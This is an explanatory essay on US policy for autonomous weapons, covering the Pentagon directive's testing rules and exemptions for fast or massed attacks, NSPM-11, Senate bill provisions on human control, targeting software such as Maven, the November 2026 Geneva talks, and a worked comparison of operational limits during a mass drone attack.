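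Some flexibility is sensible, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a town could make a ship's gun useless. But Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine the appropriate level of human judgment. If less time makes less judgment appropriate, faster attacks lower the standard even if the rule stays the same.

The requirements for testing are more concrete. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that the limit on area was new in 2023. The Pentagon also softened the wording, which had previously required tests to "ensure" these results.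 The softer wording better reflects what tests can show, because proving a very low error rate would take many days of faultless use.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but must now notify Congress. These reviews slow the development and purchase of weapons but cause no delay during an attack. Slower purchases are a real drawback, though a much smaller one than losing a ship, and the United States has accepted them for the sake of human judgment.

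### The exemption for fast and massed attacks

The most relevant exemption from senior review covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they engage equipment and not people. The exemption therefore accounts for the speed of an attack and the number of incoming weapons, but not for a shortage of operators on the attacking side. An army does not get an exemption just because it has more attack drones than pilots.

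The exempted weapons still have to pass the tests. The Department of Defense also forbids commanders to use them outside the exemption without the senior officials' approval, so a unit would need that approval before sending an interceptor that defends its base to hunt lorries.

In 2012 the Department of Defense limited this exemption to "manned" bases and to weapons on board "manned" ships and vehicles. Scharre notes that people beside the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons that are somewhere else and defend the base over a network, so their supervisor may depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

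The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed ships and vehicles, whether or not the attack is fast or massed. According to Scharre, the Pentagon could now put a supervised Aegis system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. This is hard to justify by the need for speed, because an attack that gets through does less harm when nobody is on board. A gun protecting an uncrewed ship should therefore need more certainty before it fires than one protecting a crew. The change suggests instead that the Pentagon expects to operate many uncrewed ships and doesn't want to review the defences of each type separately.

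The directive also leaves out cyber weapons altogether.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as shifting from cautious governance to fast adoption while keeping its predecessor's language on human accountability. The article suggests that the update might relax the rules for less risky weapons while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". But the directive has never contained such a requirement, so the Pentagon would have to add one.

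No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or made changes without publishing them. By law it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the public may not hear of it.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future, which says that "the speed of future warfare" and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. This is an unusually direct official statement that speed and fear of rivals could push armed forces towards autonomy. It is also a prediction, and the same document warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

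A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, this is wrong, because the exemption allows a supervised gun to fire without anyone approving the shot.

Other orders have put pressure on the people who review weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on defences against drones. Under the memo, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The memo deals with how fast the Pentagon gets equipment to units and doesn't change the rules for using these defences.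 But reviewers who have ten days and must justify every refusal will probably refuse less often.

### The Senate's provisions

Congress could put requirements into law that the Pentagon can't revise by itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the defence bill for 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. It would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review, and add several requirements:

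- people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe
- the weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- no AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and reports would supply much of the missing evidence on how often operators and machines make mistakes. The requirement that a person be able to intervene is harder to apply. A drone built to work without a radio link can't return to manual control when its link fails. If a timer that ends the attack counts as a method of termination, the provision would allow such drones, though a timer can't stop a particular mistake. If a person must be able to step in throughout the flight, the provision would ban weapons like the V2U. The committee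 seems unlikely to have intended a ban that broad, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Liang reports that the House committee's bill, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more freedom. The final bill was still unsettled when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it in the autumn. The memo of 30 November that Vincent reported still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not act on the Autonomous Warfare Command, so the Senate's rules on human control had probably not become law by then either.

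Any such rules need people to apply them. Under the Senate bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent 300. But the division that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three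 of its ten posts, a shortage that affects every project.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

CSIS wants the revised directive to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would apply to any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software. CSIS argues that when software assigns targets to hundreds of drones, the decision to strike is no longer made inside any of them. Under a rule applied to each drone separately, a drone could appear only to attack targets it is given, even though no person chose those targets.

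How much this would cover depends on the wording. As American forces use Maven, a person approves each strike it proposes, so it isn't an autonomous weapon by CSIS's definition. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and much other software. If even 100 of the Pentagon's 300 AI projects needed approval before development and again before use, the senior officials would have to conduct 200 reviews and would probably examine each one less carefully.

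Just Security argues for a narrower update, in which the Pentagon would keep its categories but explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and where AI agents that plan military operations belong. This would settle cases such as the tanks that scatter before a swarm arrives. It would be quicker to write and easier to apply, but might leave command software outside the rules on testing.

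A compromise would apply the testing and design rules to targeting software without requiring senior review for all of it. The directive already requires a weapon's display to show clearly which tasks the system performs and which the operator must perform. CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and such a display might have corrected that mistake.

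CSIS argues that Russia learns from every autonomous drone it uses and that the United States can't keep up "by deliberating". Its proposed definition isn't meant to slow the Pentagon down. But it recommends experimenting in training and exercises, which the armed forces can do without weakening any rule on combat.

### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, after discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported having binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were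 among those opposed. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

They agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years drafting an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

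The opponents gave up little. They accepted that the experts would draft a text, but the convention works by consensus, so they can still prevent it from becoming binding.

The US government has argued since 2018 that software that identifies and tracks targets can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians, so a ban might lead to more deaths. Russia and Israel have argued in earlier talks that the existing law of war is sufficient. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months. A treaty would also be much harder to amend than a Pentagon directive.

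Probably the hardest objection to answer is the fear that a treaty would restrict a country but not its rivals. American officials have said that competitors might force the United States to develop these weapons. A treaty would reassure them only if they could detect cheating, which is difficult when it may involve only software. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the major powers, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty, largely because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.

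### Limits under a mass drone attack

How justified this fear is depends on how much each limit would hinder armed forces. Suppose that 200 drones attack a base over five minutes, one every 1.5 seconds. If each approval takes 15 seconds, approving every interception would occupy ten people continuously, and few bases could keep that many ready at all hours. Weaker limits are easier to keep. The table compares the defence of this base with an attack by drones whose radio links the enemy has jammed.

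| Limit | Interceptors at the base | Attack drones with jammed links |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Survives | Survives for fixed targets, costly for moving ones |
| Duration | Survives | Survives, because a timer needs no link |
| Equipment only, no people | Survives | Survives, but rules out attacks on infantry |
| Ability to intervene | Survives for the whole defence, not for each shot | Fails |

A limit on area hinders the defenders little because the attackers come to them. If interceptors may engage only within 10 km of the base, the defenders have 200 seconds to stop a drone flying at 180 km/h and 90 seconds to stop one flying at 400 km/h. A limit on duration hinders them even less. If permission for automatic fire expires after 15 minutes, an officer has to give it 32 times during an eight-hour raid, and may give it with little thought towards the end.

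Limits on area are harder to apply to attack drones. Tanks that scatter at 30 km/h can be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so drones that follow them may need to search 314 square kilometres. Confining the drones to a radius of 2 km would cut the area to about 13 square kilometres but let most of the tanks escape. The drones must also be able to determine their position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. A small area does not guarantee safety either, since a drone confined to one petrol station, as in the reported case in Zaporizhzhia, can still kill the people there.

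The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. A ban on targeting people would not limit the base's defenders, because attack drones have no crew, but it would limit an army in Ukraine, since many of its targets are soldiers on foot.

A supervisor cannot veto individual shots when they come every 1.5 seconds, but can still switch off the whole defence. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and react, the defence will begin about 13 more engagements before the shutdown. The switch limits how long an error continues, and is useful mainly when the same error recurs.

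The fear of being bound is therefore a weak reason to reject limits on area, duration and target type for defences like this one, because a government could adopt all three alone and lose almost nothing. It is a much stronger reason to resist a duty to keep attack drones under human control, because an enemy could then stop the drones by jamming their radio links. A force that wants to keep control anyway has to use drones that don't depend on radio, such as fibre-optic ones, and accept their shorter range.
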